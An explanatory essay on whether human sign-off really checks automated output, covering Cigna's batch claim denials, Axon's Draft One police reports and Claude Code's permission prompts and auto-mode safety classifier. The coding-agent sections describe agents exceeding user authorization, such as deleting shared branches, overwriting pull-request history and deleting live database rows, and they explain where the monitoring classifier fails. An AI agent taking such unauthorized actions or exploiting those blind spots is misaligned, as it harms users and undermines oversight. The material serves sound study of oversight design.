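Other requirements needed hardly any work. The law requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. The startup's chatbot already had a name, an icon and an opening message that made this clear, so checking and writing it up took about two hours. The developers had also designed the product so that people reviewed the AI's output, which met much of the requirement for human oversight.

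The team rated technical documentation, formal risk management and data governance as a lot of effort for little benefit. For the documentation, Jarvers interviewed three developers and drew diagrams of the system with them, which took about eight hours in total. The developers considered its value beyond compliance "negligible" and worried about keeping it up to date. They already looked for risks when they tested and debugged, and thought a formal risk management process would mainly serve auditors. Data governance was difficult partly because they used other companies' models and did not know what the law required of them.

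The developers were glad to have the logs and saw little use for the diagrams, even though logging took four times as long. The amount of work evidently mattered less to them than who would benefit from it, another example of Grudin's work-benefit gap. The comparison between logs and diagrams isn't exact, since the diagrams were only a first part of the documentation and would need constant updating.

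A log that suits developers may still be incomplete for an investigator. The startup's tool recorded which customer organization had used the system but not which person, which is enough to trace a fault but not to find out who accepted a bad result. Recording individual users would have meant changing how they log in, and might have raised privacy problems.

After the workshop, one participant wrote that governance now seemed "less like a necessary evil". But participants put their names on the survey, and the colleague responsible for governance collected it. Seven of the eight still agreed that governance requirements competed with product improvements for time and resources. The researchers followed the work for only eight weeks, in a company that already held two relevant certifications and had a manager willing to pay for the workshop.

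### Whether to make the forms compulsory

Many researchers fear that compulsory forms produce box-ticking. Deng and colleagues point to Lauren Edelman's research on American anti-discrimination law. The law left employers unsure what they had to do, so they set up personnel procedures. Courts came to accept these procedures as evidence of good faith, even where treatment of staff had not changed. This decoupling of procedure from practice gave employers legal protection. Deng and colleagues think the same may be starting to happen with responsible AI.

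The opposite worry is that most staff will do nothing unless they have to. One developer would use the templates only if somebody made her, and for years fairness testing depended on a few volunteers. The case of privacy suggests that laws can shift attention. Privacy came first in all four surveys that compared practitioners' concerns, and it has the best-established law behind it. Practitioners in Europe often said they had learned about responsible AI through EU rules. However, the survey rankings don't show whether practitioners protect privacy.

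Compulsory processes can also fail because managers, as well as data scientists, avoid them. Gonzalez (2026), in *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance processes*, reports a survey by the consultancy EY in which 47 percent of AI decision-makers knew that their organization had bypassed its governance processes to deploy AI faster. EY sells advice on AI governance, and the figure doesn't show how many projects skipped a check.

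Seven participants in the experiment by Nahar and colleagues came from companies where responsible-AI assessments were already routine and enforced. The three who got bland stories listed only obvious harms, and one asked, "Okay, is this the end of it?" The four who got vivid stories thought harder about the risks and about their own part in them. The sample is small, but the result suggests that vivid stories can get people who are used to ticking boxes to think seriously about the questions.

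This evidence supports a fairly good case for some kind of requirement, because voluntary forms mostly reach people who already care. There is much less evidence that a requirement reduces harm. Neither Nahar and colleagues nor Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos compared teams that had to complete an assessment with similar teams that did not have to, and neither measured harm to the people who use the systems.

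What the rule requires probably matters too. Deng and colleagues would rather companies justify their trade-offs and show what they did about each risk than fill in a rigid template. A team could also write that justification after the fact, as one team did for its clients. That would be harder if a reviewer had to see the risks while the design could still change and had the authority to delay the release.

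## Signing off on machine output: insurance denials and police reports

The doctors who review claims at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, formally have the authority that many algorithm review boards lack. When Cigna's software marks a claim for denial on medical grounds, the denial goes out only after a doctor signs it. But a 2023 investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum found that the doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna saved money when they signed quickly, so it had little reason to slow them down.

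### Cigna's batches of denials

Cigna calls the system PXDX, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". The company keeps a list of the diagnoses for which it considers each test or treatment acceptable. Software compares claims with the list and sends the mismatches to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims. Former employees told the reporters that medical directors signed these denials in batches without seeing the patients' records. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to sign 50.

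At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. At five minutes each, they would have taken 25,000 hours, the work of more than 70 doctors employed full time for the two months. Alan Muney, the former pediatrician whose team built PXDX, said that reviewing every denial by hand would mean hiring many more medical directors.

Cigna could also have paid the claims, as it had often done before. An ordinary denial went through a nurse and then a doctor, which could cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as many of the claims were worth. PXDX made small claims worth denying, but only if the doctor's sign-off cost almost nothing.

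In a 2014 presentation, Cigna estimated that adding one nerve test to the list would let it deny more than 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying, and save about $2.4 million. That is roughly $135 per denial, so a review costing $150 would have cost more than the denial saved. Cigna added the test, even though it had acknowledged in the presentation that the denials would "create a negative customer experience".

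Cigna's medical directors received a monthly scorecard showing how quickly they had cleared PXDX cases. One of them denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. ProPublica doesn't mention a score for how often a doctor's denials were wrong. Appeals would have provided little of that information, since Cigna expected only 5 percent of patients to appeal.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said PXDX existed to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to say the system let doctors reject claims without examining them, but declined to explain further. It also pointed out that these reviews happen after treatment and so don't prevent care, but a denial can still leave the patient with the bill.

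Muney defended PXDX as a cheap way to identify claims that Cigna had a right to refuse. That may be true of many of the claims. The reporters had figures for volume and speed, but no sample of patient files to show how many denials were mistaken. ProPublica later reported that members of Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans (private plans for people in the federal Medicare program) appealed about one in five refusals of requests for medical procedures, and that about 80 percent of the appeals succeeded. Those refusals came before treatment and did not necessarily involve PXDX, and people probably appeal when they have a strong case, so the 80 percent figure can't be applied to the 300,000 denials.

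### What courts and states have done

Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023. Cigna's *Motion to Dismiss* (2024) argued that two of them had no standing because their claims had not been denied through PXDX. On 31 March 2025 the judge allowed the claims for unfair competition and breach of fiduciary duty, the duty to act in the interests of a plan's members, to continue, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). Those claims survived because Cigna's own terms required a human doctor to evaluate whether care was needed. Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) reported that the judge dismissed the claims for the denied benefits but let the patients amend them.

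By August 2026, only two of the six named plaintiffs remained, after the *Stipulation of Dismissal of Plaintiff Abdulhussein Abbas* (2026) removed one of the last three. In a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) later that month, both sides asked for more time to gather evidence. The court had not yet decided whether the two could represent other patients, or whether a signature after 1.2 seconds counts as a doctor's evaluation. A similar suit accuses UnitedHealth of using an algorithm called nH Predict to cut off care for older patients. Potter (2026) reports in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* that the suit has survived a major challenge and that the company has had to hand over internal information.

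Some states have tightened their rules. California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, reserves decisions about medical necessity for doctors and other qualified health professionals, and requires any software involved to consider the patient's own circumstances. An Arizona law that took effect in July 2026 requires a medical director to review each medical-necessity denial individually and to use independent judgment. Neither law specifies how long a review should take. Federal law exempts many self-funded employer plans from state insurance rules.

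### Draft One and the missing draft

Axon, which makes Tasers and many American police body cameras, sells Draft One, a program that writes police reports. According to Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), an officer can request a draft five minutes after the camera stops recording. The software works from a transcript of the audio, not the video, and leaves bracketed gaps where the officer must add something. After editing the text, the officer types their name under a statement that they have reviewed the report in detail and are willing to testify to its accuracy.

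The department hopes to save time, and every minute an officer spends checking the draft reduces the saving. A white paper by the civil liberties group ACLU (2024) cites a randomized trial in which the software saved officers no time. Some departments report that it does save time.

In July 2025, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, published an investigation based on public records from police departments and Axon's manuals. It found that Draft One did not keep the text it generated. If an officer used another company's records system, they copied the edited report into it, and the original draft was lost when they closed the window. The logs recorded that an officer had requested a draft and signed the statement, but not which sentences the officer had written.

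Suppose a report states that a man made a threatening gesture. The officer may have seen it, or the software may have inferred it from something someone said. Without the draft, a defence lawyer can only find out which by asking the officer.

An Axon product manager told a roundtable that the company chose "by design" not to save the original draft, because it did not want to create "more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. Another Axon representative argued that nobody expects an officer using a word processor to save every draft. The comparison is weak, because when an officer types alone, there is no question of whether the officer or the software wrote a bad sentence. In a written response to questions about the product, Axon said that Draft One's safeguards made its use "visible at every stage". The logs do show that somebody used the software, but not which wording it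 contributed.

Even finding out which reports had been written with Draft One could be hard. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they could not list theirs. The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office in Florida found more than 3,000 from about four months, because its officers had to include a disclosure naming the software, and a clerk could search for that name. The police in Frederick, Colorado, could no longer search this way after they turned off the automatic disclosure, according to EFF's guide to requesting such records. Axon has since added a usage report that covers a whole department.

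### Squirrels, and other checks on reading

Draft One has two optional settings meant to make officers read what they sign. One inserts absurd sentences into the draft, such as a claim that an international spy network turned out to be a group of highly trained squirrels. The officer can't submit or copy out the whole report until they remove those sentences. The other requires the officer to change at least 10, 20, 30 or 40 percent of the words, though a department can have the software only warn officers who change less.

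The inserted sentences are a simple seeded test that can catch an officer who hasn't looked at the draft at all. But an officer who skims for them could still miss a "yeah" that meant "I'm listening" and reads like a confession in the report. The log entries described in Axon's guide don't record how often officers miss a planted sentence on the first attempt, so the department learns little about how carefully they read. StateScoop reports that Code Four, a smaller company, plants unusual words such as "axolotl" in its drafts for the same purpose.

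The minimum-change setting is easier to game. Moving words around counts as changing them, so an officer could satisfy it by shifting a few sentences without correcting anything. An officer with an accurate draft would have to make pointless edits. The signature requirement also has a gap, because officers can copy up to half of a draft in short pieces before the software prompts them to sign.

Departments can block Axon's software from drafting reports on certain types of incident, and by default the software doesn't draft reports on felonies or arrests. Axon anticipated one form of gaming, in which an officer who has been refused a draft changes the incident type to get one. The log shows these changes, but that only helps if somebody reads it.

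Departments choose whether to use either reading check, and many seem not to want them. The ACLU paper quotes Axon's chief executive saying that the planted errors had received "not-great feedback" from agencies. Marketplace's *Police departments are quietly disabling safeguards for AI-generated reports* (2025), a summary of reporting by Tekendra Parmar for *Mother Jones*, describes departments turning off tools that would show which reports AI had written. Neither source gives the number of departments that use each setting.

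Police spokespeople say that officers check the drafts. Frederick's spokesperson, for example, told Westword (2025) that officers "thoroughly" review and edit them. That may be true, but a department that keeps no drafts has no good way to confirm it. In Heber City, Utah, a draft made the obvious error of claiming that an officer had turned into a frog, apparently because a film was playing in the background. According to Tangermann's *Cops Forced to Explain Why AI Generated Police Report Claimed Officer Transformed*, the police there said this was when they learned the importance of correcting the reports.

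### California's rule on first drafts

Since January 2026, California's *Penal Code section 13663* has required police to keep the first AI draft of a report for as long as they keep the official report. The report must name the program and state that AI wrote some or all of it, and the officer must sign to confirm that the facts are correct. The department must also keep a record of who used the software and which recordings it worked from. The San Diego Police Department's order *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) notes that every department needs a policy on this, even if it uses no AI.

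When the governor signed the law in October 2025, EFF noted that Draft One could not then comply. Axon had defended deleting drafts as a design choice, but that December, after a large state had required it to retain them, the company announced a setting to do so.

The setting is off by default, which Axon says gives departments time to update their policies. It saves only the text that the software first produced, before any edits or planted errors, so the draft can be compared with the signed report to see what the officer changed. California doesn't require anyone to make this comparison. An unchanged draft doesn't prove that the officer was careless, since the draft may have been right, and a supervisor would have to check it against the recording to find out.

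Prosecutors can also demand more than the law does. In King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, they refuse any police narrative written with AI's help, according to EFF's review of 2025. Police there can hardly ignore the rule, because they need the prosecutors to take their cases.

### What a signature excuses, and who takes the blame

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that a required signature can do more harm than good. Green reviewed 41 policies that rely on people to oversee government algorithms. Some ban decisions made by software alone, some require that officials be free to overrule it, and some ask for "meaningful" human involvement. The research Green surveyed suggests that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies rely on. They defer to wrong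 advice, overrule good advice, and often can't tell the two apart.

According to Green, such policies therefore legitimize flawed systems. An agency can answer complaints about an algorithm by pointing to the official who checks it, without having to show that the algorithm is fit for the job or that the official catches its mistakes. The same objection applies to Article 14 of the EU AI Act where nobody tests whether overseers succeed. Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review before adopting the system.

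Cigna is a private company, but PXDX fits this argument well. Many states require a doctor's review before an insurer refuses a claim on medical grounds, and the signature made a software decision look like a doctor's. A former executive said that some at Cigna thought the system might fall into a "legal gray zone", and that the legal department approved it.

The lawsuit complicates Green's argument. The patients' surviving claims depend on Cigna's promise that a doctor would evaluate their care. If Cigna had openly promised only a software check, the patients would have had less to sue over. A requirement for human review can give people a way to challenge a sham review, although this case has gone on for more than three years without a verdict.

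*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, compares the person who signs to the part of a car that is built to collapse in a crash. That part protects the driver, but in a moral crumple zone the nearest human operator protects the technology and the company behind it by taking the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where much of the blame fell on the operators. A valve had stuck open, but the light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent the command to close it. People also use the term "liability sponge" for someone whose main use to an organization is to absorb responsibility in this way.

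Draft One's signed statement puts responsibility on the officer. ACLU commentary objects that Axon stresses the duty of officers and departments to catch the software's errors, even though many officers predictably won't. The ACLU of Oregon makes a similar point about another Axon product, which summarizes department policy for officers and then tells them to check the official source.

An officer is less helpless than the operators at Three Mile Island were, because the officer was at the scene and can correct the draft. EFF worries that an officer could lie and then blame the software. Keeping the software's draft could clear an officer whom the software misled and expose one who added a lie.

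Cigna's denial letters carried doctors' names, but the patients sued the company. The doctors received some bad publicity and have so far faced little of the legal risk. Their signatures did more to let the denials go out than to shield Cigna from blame.

### When the reviewer changed the decision

Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, had a $350 blood test in 2021 that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna used PXDX to deny the claim. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, even though the test was meant to find out whether he had one. He then took the case to an outside reviewer, as his plan allowed. A doctor who did not work for Cigna read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid.

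The second Cigna doctor had evidently looked at the records, but that was not enough to overturn the denial. The outside doctor also had no stake in the outcome and could reverse the decision. This is one case, and it reached an outside reviewer only because a physician disputed $350 for seven months.

Better evidence comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Software gives them a risk score for each report. For a time, a technical fault produced wrong scores for some of the families, which let researchers check whether staff followed them. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the software when its score was wrong, even where overruling it required a supervisor's approval. The staff had other information, such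 as what the caller had told them, and were not expected to clear cases within seconds. The study measured decisions to investigate, so it doesn't show whether children were safer.

Green's pessimism about human oversight therefore seems too general. People can catch a machine's mistakes when they have evidence the machine lacked, time to consider it and the power to act on it. Police officers have such evidence because they remember the incident. According to former employees, Cigna's medical directors did not have the patient's records in front of them.

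Improving review depends heavily on whether the employer wants reviewers to succeed. A tired reviewer and one whose employer wants only a signature will both approve nearly everything, and their logs will look alike. An employer can help a tired reviewer by assigning fewer cases and reducing false alarms, much as hospitals have tried to do for doctors who override drug alerts. But an employer that profits from quick signatures has no reason to make those changes. Giving Cigna's doctors five minutes per claim would have eliminated the savings PXDX was built to produce, and the company was sending those doctors scorecards on their speed.

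Police departments are harder to judge. They have reason to want accurate reports, since a false one can ruin a prosecution, and a chief might turn off the planted sentences about squirrels simply because officers find them insulting. A chief who wants to know whether officers read their drafts can turn on Axon's retention setting and compare a sample of signed reports with the drafts and the recordings.

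## Coding agents: permission prompts, plans and code review

Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, planted a dangerous command among the approval requests shown to 1,053 people, and about one in seven refused it. Anthropic published the result in August 2026 to explain why it was replacing human approval with an automated check as the default setting, so it had an interest in the outcome. By contrast, ProPublica had no figures for how many of Cigna's quick denials were mistaken, and Axon's logs don't record how often a police officer overlooks a planted sentence.

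### How Claude Code asks for permission

A developer gives Claude Code a task in ordinary language, such as fixing a bug in a login page. The agent reads files, edits them and runs commands on the developer's computer. In Manual mode, according to Anthropic's documentation, the developer gets an approval prompt before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network.

Developers can reduce the number of prompts with allow-rules, which approve a type of command in advance. A narrow rule might cover a tool that tidies the layout of code. A rule for every command beginning with "python" looks just as harmless but approves almost anything, because Python is a general programming language. A Python command can delete a folder or upload it to a website. Deny-rules block commands and apply in every mode. Anthropic explains that the program itself enforces these rules, whereas a written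 instruction to the agent only influences what it tries to do.

In bypass mode, the program skips nearly all permission prompts. A sandbox limits what a command can reach, for example to one folder with no internet connection, so a mistake does limited damage even if nobody is watching. But somebody has to configure each new capability, and any work that needs the network breaks the isolation, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

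In auto mode, a second language model, which Anthropic calls the classifier, approves actions instead of the developer. The agent can read files and edit those inside the project without the classifier's approval. For most other actions, the classifier makes a quick first judgement that errs on the side of blocking, then reasons at more length about anything it flagged. It receives the developer's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those can't persuade it. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and usually looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the program goes back to asking the developer for approval.

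In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", which are separate lines of work on the same code. The agent found branches on the shared server and tried to delete them. The classifier should block this because the request was vague, nobody could undo the deletion, and the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

### What developers did with the prompts

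According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97 percent of permission prompts. An earlier article from the company put the figure at 93 percent. Anthropic thinks such a high rate suggests that many users approve prompts without reading them.

They may well do so, but the approval rate doesn't prove it, just as override rates for drug alerts don't show whether doctors are missing real dangers. Anthropic says that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, so the three refusals could be the right ones.

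Users rejected 39 percent of the plans that Claude presented for approval, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they examine plans more closely than commands. In plan mode, the agent studies the code and proposes what to do before it edits anything. The developer can approve the plan or choose "No, keep planning" and say what to change. Many rejections may therefore be ordinary redrafting by developers who preferred a different approach, whereas refusing a command interrupts work already under way. The 39 percent figure suggests that developers still cared what the agent did, but it doesn't measure how often they caught bad plans. Developers also have more reason to review plans, because correcting one leads to better code, while reading the sixtieth command of the day usually brings them no benefit.

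People's efforts to avoid the prompts are stronger evidence of how they felt about them. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Sixty-two percent of users had at some point used bypass mode or told the program not to ask again about shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer's operating system. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written an allow-rule for such commands, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Many of these rules were very broad. Anthropic reports that 5 percent allowed any command and another 43 percent had rules like the "python" one, but doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all active users or only of those who had written a rule.

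The product itself provides all of these workarounds. The approval rate doesn't include sessions without prompts, so the developers most tired of approving commands were often missing from it entirely.

*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories on Anthropic's website, reports that engineers at the self-driving company Nuro hated monitoring permission prompts, but the company considered skipping them too dangerous to allow. Before auto mode came out, Nuro engineer Kai Zhou had started building a substitute in which a small model approved the routine 90 percent of actions and sent anything sensitive to a person.

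### One dangerous command among the harmless ones

For its experiment, a seeded test, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what it presented as a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed.

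The testers refused the command in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6 percent. The classifier, given the same commands, blocked 937, or 89 percent. It blocked 800 that the tester had approved, and testers refused only six that it would have allowed, so both stopped the command in 137 cases and neither did in 110.

The testers would have added little as a second check on the classifier. They caught six of the 116 commands it missed, about 5 percent. Requiring approval from both would have raised the total stopped from 937 to 943, but people would have gone back to seeing every prompt. A person might add more by reviewing only a few difficult cases, with time to think about them.

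Testers stopped about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The decline fits approval fatigue, and also the findings of research on rare events. But fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because testers missed about 83 percent of the commands even early on. A company that cut the number of prompts but had people approve the rest in the same way might still catch few of the dangerous commands.

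Anthropic doesn't say whether it planted the command at a random point. If the timing wasn't random, some of the fall may come from differences between testers, since a tester who got through 50 prompts might have been clicking faster from the start.

The setting probably affected the results too. A developer at work knows which folder holds three years of customer data and is likely to notice a command that would delete it. The testers didn't know the projects this way and had nothing of their own to lose. They could reasonably have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do lasting damage, and being paid to complete a coding task gave them a reason to keep going. But knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful than usual. The 13.6 percent is therefore a poor estimate of what developers catch on their own projects, and could be too low or too high.

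Each tester saw only one planted command, so the experiment can't show whether anyone was reliably careful. Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used, and if there were only a few, the classifier's 89 percent may depend heavily on which ones they were. Anthropic also ran the test, designed the classifier, chose what counted as dangerous and sells the product. Even so, the choice of commands would have to have been extremely lopsided to produce the gap between 13.6 and 89 percent alone.

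A catch rate should also be read alongside a false-alarm rate, since a classifier that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command. The account of the experiment doesn't include a false-alarm rate. In the earlier article, Anthropic reported that the classifier blocked 0.4 percent of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from its employees' work. At Gusto, a company that makes software for small businesses, about 10 percent of sessions contained at least one block. These figures are compatible because a session can contain many actions.

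Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that the company's safety software had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. But developers chose their own mode, and some leave auto mode when the work is dangerous. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at Gusto, told Vorwerck that he does this when an agent is working on live systems, and then checks each action by hand. If many people do the same, manual sessions will contain more serious harm because they involve riskier work.

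### What the classifier missed

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, accepted in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that auto mode was better than constantly asking people to approve commands. But he pointed out that a check with an 89 percent catch rate still lets through 11 percent. He wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about deliberate attacks, and preferred to find ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

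The earlier article gives a better idea of what the classifier misses. Anthropic had collected 52 cases in which an agent, trying to help, went beyond what the user had authorized. An employee had refused the action at the time, or somebody had flagged it later. The classifier missed 17 percent of these, or about nine. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but was wrong about whether the user had agreed to it. For example, it treated a request to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, a proposed change to shared code) as permission to overwrite the change's history. In other cases, it treated one earlier approval as permission for something similar.

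Developers know better than any classifier what they meant by "clean up". Asking the person makes most sense in these cases, where the answer also depends least on technical skill. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. It wrote that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone already approving each action carefully, and advised against using it in place of careful human review on critical systems. The sample is small, and Anthropic has since changed the classifier, so the 17 percent figure may no longer hold.

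The default has changed for most users. From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans started in auto mode unless the user or an administrator had chosen otherwise. By November, Anthropic's documentation listed auto mode as the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan. One exception is organizations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, whose sessions start in Manual mode. Administrators can also turn auto mode off.

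### How seventeen developers oversee their agents

The classifier checks only whether an action is dangerous, so developers still have to judge whether the code is any good. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) describes how developers do this. The three researchers, all at Microsoft, interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. Sixteen of them used agents for their jobs at least several times a week.

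They found at least four kinds of oversight work. Some of it happened before the agent got a task, when developers wrote standing instructions or listed things it must never delete. One developer called the instruction file the most important asset in the setup, while another had never really looked at the settings. Developers then planned with the agent by breaking tasks into small pieces, arguing with it about its design, and sometimes writing the central lines of code themselves to show what they wanted. One had learned "as a hard lesson" not to leave the agent alone, because it would make an important technical decision in one part of a project and contradict it hours later.

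Hardly any developers watched the agent while it worked. Those who did mostly skimmed its log or noticed that it was taking unusually long. The researchers suspect that watching seemed unnecessary because the tasks were small. When developers saw an agent going wrong, some found it easier to stop it and start again than to correct it.

Of the four kinds of oversight, developers talked most about reviewing the finished code. They found it hard because they had not written the code and did not know it well. One spent a long time trying to make a change as small as adjusting a font size. When the agent fixed one fault, it might also have changed something else, so the developer had to reread everything. How carefully they read depended on what the code was for. One developer read and approved every line of code that would go into a larger system, because colleagues would rely on him to know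 how it worked. Others let the agent "run wild" on prototypes they meant to throw away.

The developers used shortcuts to review work between these extremes. Many judged the result by the plan, assuming the agent had followed it, and many treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. They also skimmed summaries and function names for anything odd, and trusted the agent in areas they knew little about. One developer released a feature in a programming language he had not known a month before, after reviewing every line and deciding that the lines "looked legit".

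Tests can lose their value as a check when the agent writes both the tests and the code. Suppose a shop wants to give a discount on orders over $100, but the agent writes code that also gives it on orders of exactly $100. The agent may repeat the mistake in the test, which will then pass because it checks the code against the agent's misreading of the request. One developer who saw this problem argued that a person must review the tests and take full responsibility for them, and that nobody would then need to read the code. But the reviewer would still have to read the tests carefully, which can be just as tedious.

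Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to more output than anyone can read, not as laziness. That is fair, since most of the developers could explain what they were doing and why, but it doesn't show that the shortcuts work. The researchers did not watch anyone review code or count the mistakes that got through, so we don't know which of the four shortcuts lets the most mistakes through. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, because developers elsewhere had signed confidentiality agreements and were reluctant to talk.

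The interviews also describe agents as they were in the summer of 2025, when developers gave them small jobs and checked the results one by one. By 2026, Zhou was starting an agent at ten in the evening and finding three pull requests in the morning. Developers can't follow an agent's log while they sleep, so oversight of overnight runs depends more on the plan and the final review.

### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

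One response is to require approval from someone more senior. News reports in March 2026 described such a rule at Amazon, but the company denies having one.

The dispute began with an outage in December 2025 that affected a tool Amazon's cloud customers use to track their costs. The *Financial Times* linked it to Amazon's coding agent, Kiro. According to The Stack, one employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent resolve a problem without intervening. Amazon blamed "user error", saying that somebody had set up access controls wrongly and that the same thing could have happened with any tool. It still introduced "mandatory peer review for production access", meaning access to the live systems customers use. In its statement, which TechTarget dates to 20 February 2026, Amazon didn't explain who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by agents.

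Amazon's shopping site then had several outages in early March. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, relays a *Financial Times* report about an email from Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president. According to that report, junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to approve their AI-assisted changes. Amazon told Rogelberg that these engineers did not need such approval. In a public statement, Amazon denied reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools, and said that only one of the outages involved AI tools and none involved code written by AI.

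*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes internal documents, reported by CNBC, in which Treadwell wrote that safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully established and that Amazon would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most important parts of the shopping site. The *Financial Times* saw two versions of a document prepared for a meeting about the outages. Only the first listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a run of incidents. Somebody may have removed an embarrassing cause or corrected a mistake. An investigator who had only the final version would not know that AI-assisted changes had ever been listed.

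Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* summarizes other reports of a temporary programme covering about 335 critical systems. Engineers had to get extra approvals, document their changes and pass automated checks. If those reports are right, they are consistent with Amazon's denial, because the rules covered every change to a critical system, whether a person or an AI wrote it, and so were not specific to AI. Amazon itself has confirmed that it added peer review after the December outage.

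Whether or not Amazon ever adopted it, senior sign-off takes up senior engineers' time. Suppose a senior engineer supports eight juniors, each of whom uses an agent to produce five changes a day. At 15 minutes per change, reviewing all 40 would take ten hours. The senior engineer would have to turn most of them away, hold up the team or start skimming. The juniors would benefit from the agents' speed while the senior engineer did the extra checking. Research on boards that approve software changes gives further reason to doubt senior sign-off.

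The rule applies to AI-written code, so it would also have missed the one AI-related incident that Amazon acknowledges, in which an engineer acted on bad advice that an AI tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki. None of the reports gives the number of changes that reviewers stopped or shows whether outages became rarer.

### What is left for people to do

Having a classifier review commands instead of the developer seems to solve much of the problem when the commands are clearly dangerous. The classifier doesn't tire, and it spares developers tedious work whose benefit they rarely see. Developers who would otherwise use bypass mode may gain the most, since they get a check they didn't have before and have no habit of careful review to lose.

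Some of the work moves to whoever configures the classifier. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* explains how an organization lists the code stores, storage areas and internet domains it trusts. An administrator who wrongly adds a public storage area weakens the check for everyone, whereas a developer who clicks "allow" too quickly makes one mistake. Whoever has to keep the list up to date may have little contact with the developers who depend on it.

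Developers also keep some decisions for themselves. Zhou uses auto mode for all his own coding but goes back to approving actions when the agent reviews a colleague's work on his behalf. Evan Magnussen, an engineering manager at the health technology company Garner Health, set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Anthropic chose to feature both customers, so they are hardly typical. But their choices suggest that people will put up with interruptions when the agent's work goes to others under their name.

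More of the checking now happens at the start, on the plan, and at the end, on the code. When Claude Code presents a plan, the first option on the usual menu approves it and switches to auto mode. The developer may then see nothing more until the work is finished. This relies on the assumption that the agent will do what the plan describes, which Dhanorkar and colleagues often heard. The classifier doesn't test that assumption for ordinary edits, because it lets the agent freely change files inside the project. Anthropic reasons that people can review those edits afterwards.

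People also have more code to review. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode produce about 25 percent more pull requests, though keen users may have adopted it first. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of information security, writes in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025, and that Claude writes about 80 percent of the code added to its shared codebase. He found that the teams could move only as fast as people could review code.

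Anthropic responded by automating much of the review as well, with several agents looking for different kinds of fault in each proposed change. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that 54 percent of pull requests now get substantive comments, up from 16 percent. These figures don't show whether the comments are correct, but Clinton says the agents must write a proof that each fault is real. He also estimates that the automated reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's chat service.

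The product announcement says that approving a pull request is "still a human call". Clinton describes a more mixed practice inside Anthropic. People must approve changes to critical code, and some whole codebases require strict human approval. Elsewhere, agents can approve changes, and people check a sample afterwards, weighted towards the riskier ones. Before a new AI reviewer can approve changes, it posts its comments for people to approve, and the security team tries to slip bad changes past it. Clinton doesn't publish the results of these tests or the size of the sample.

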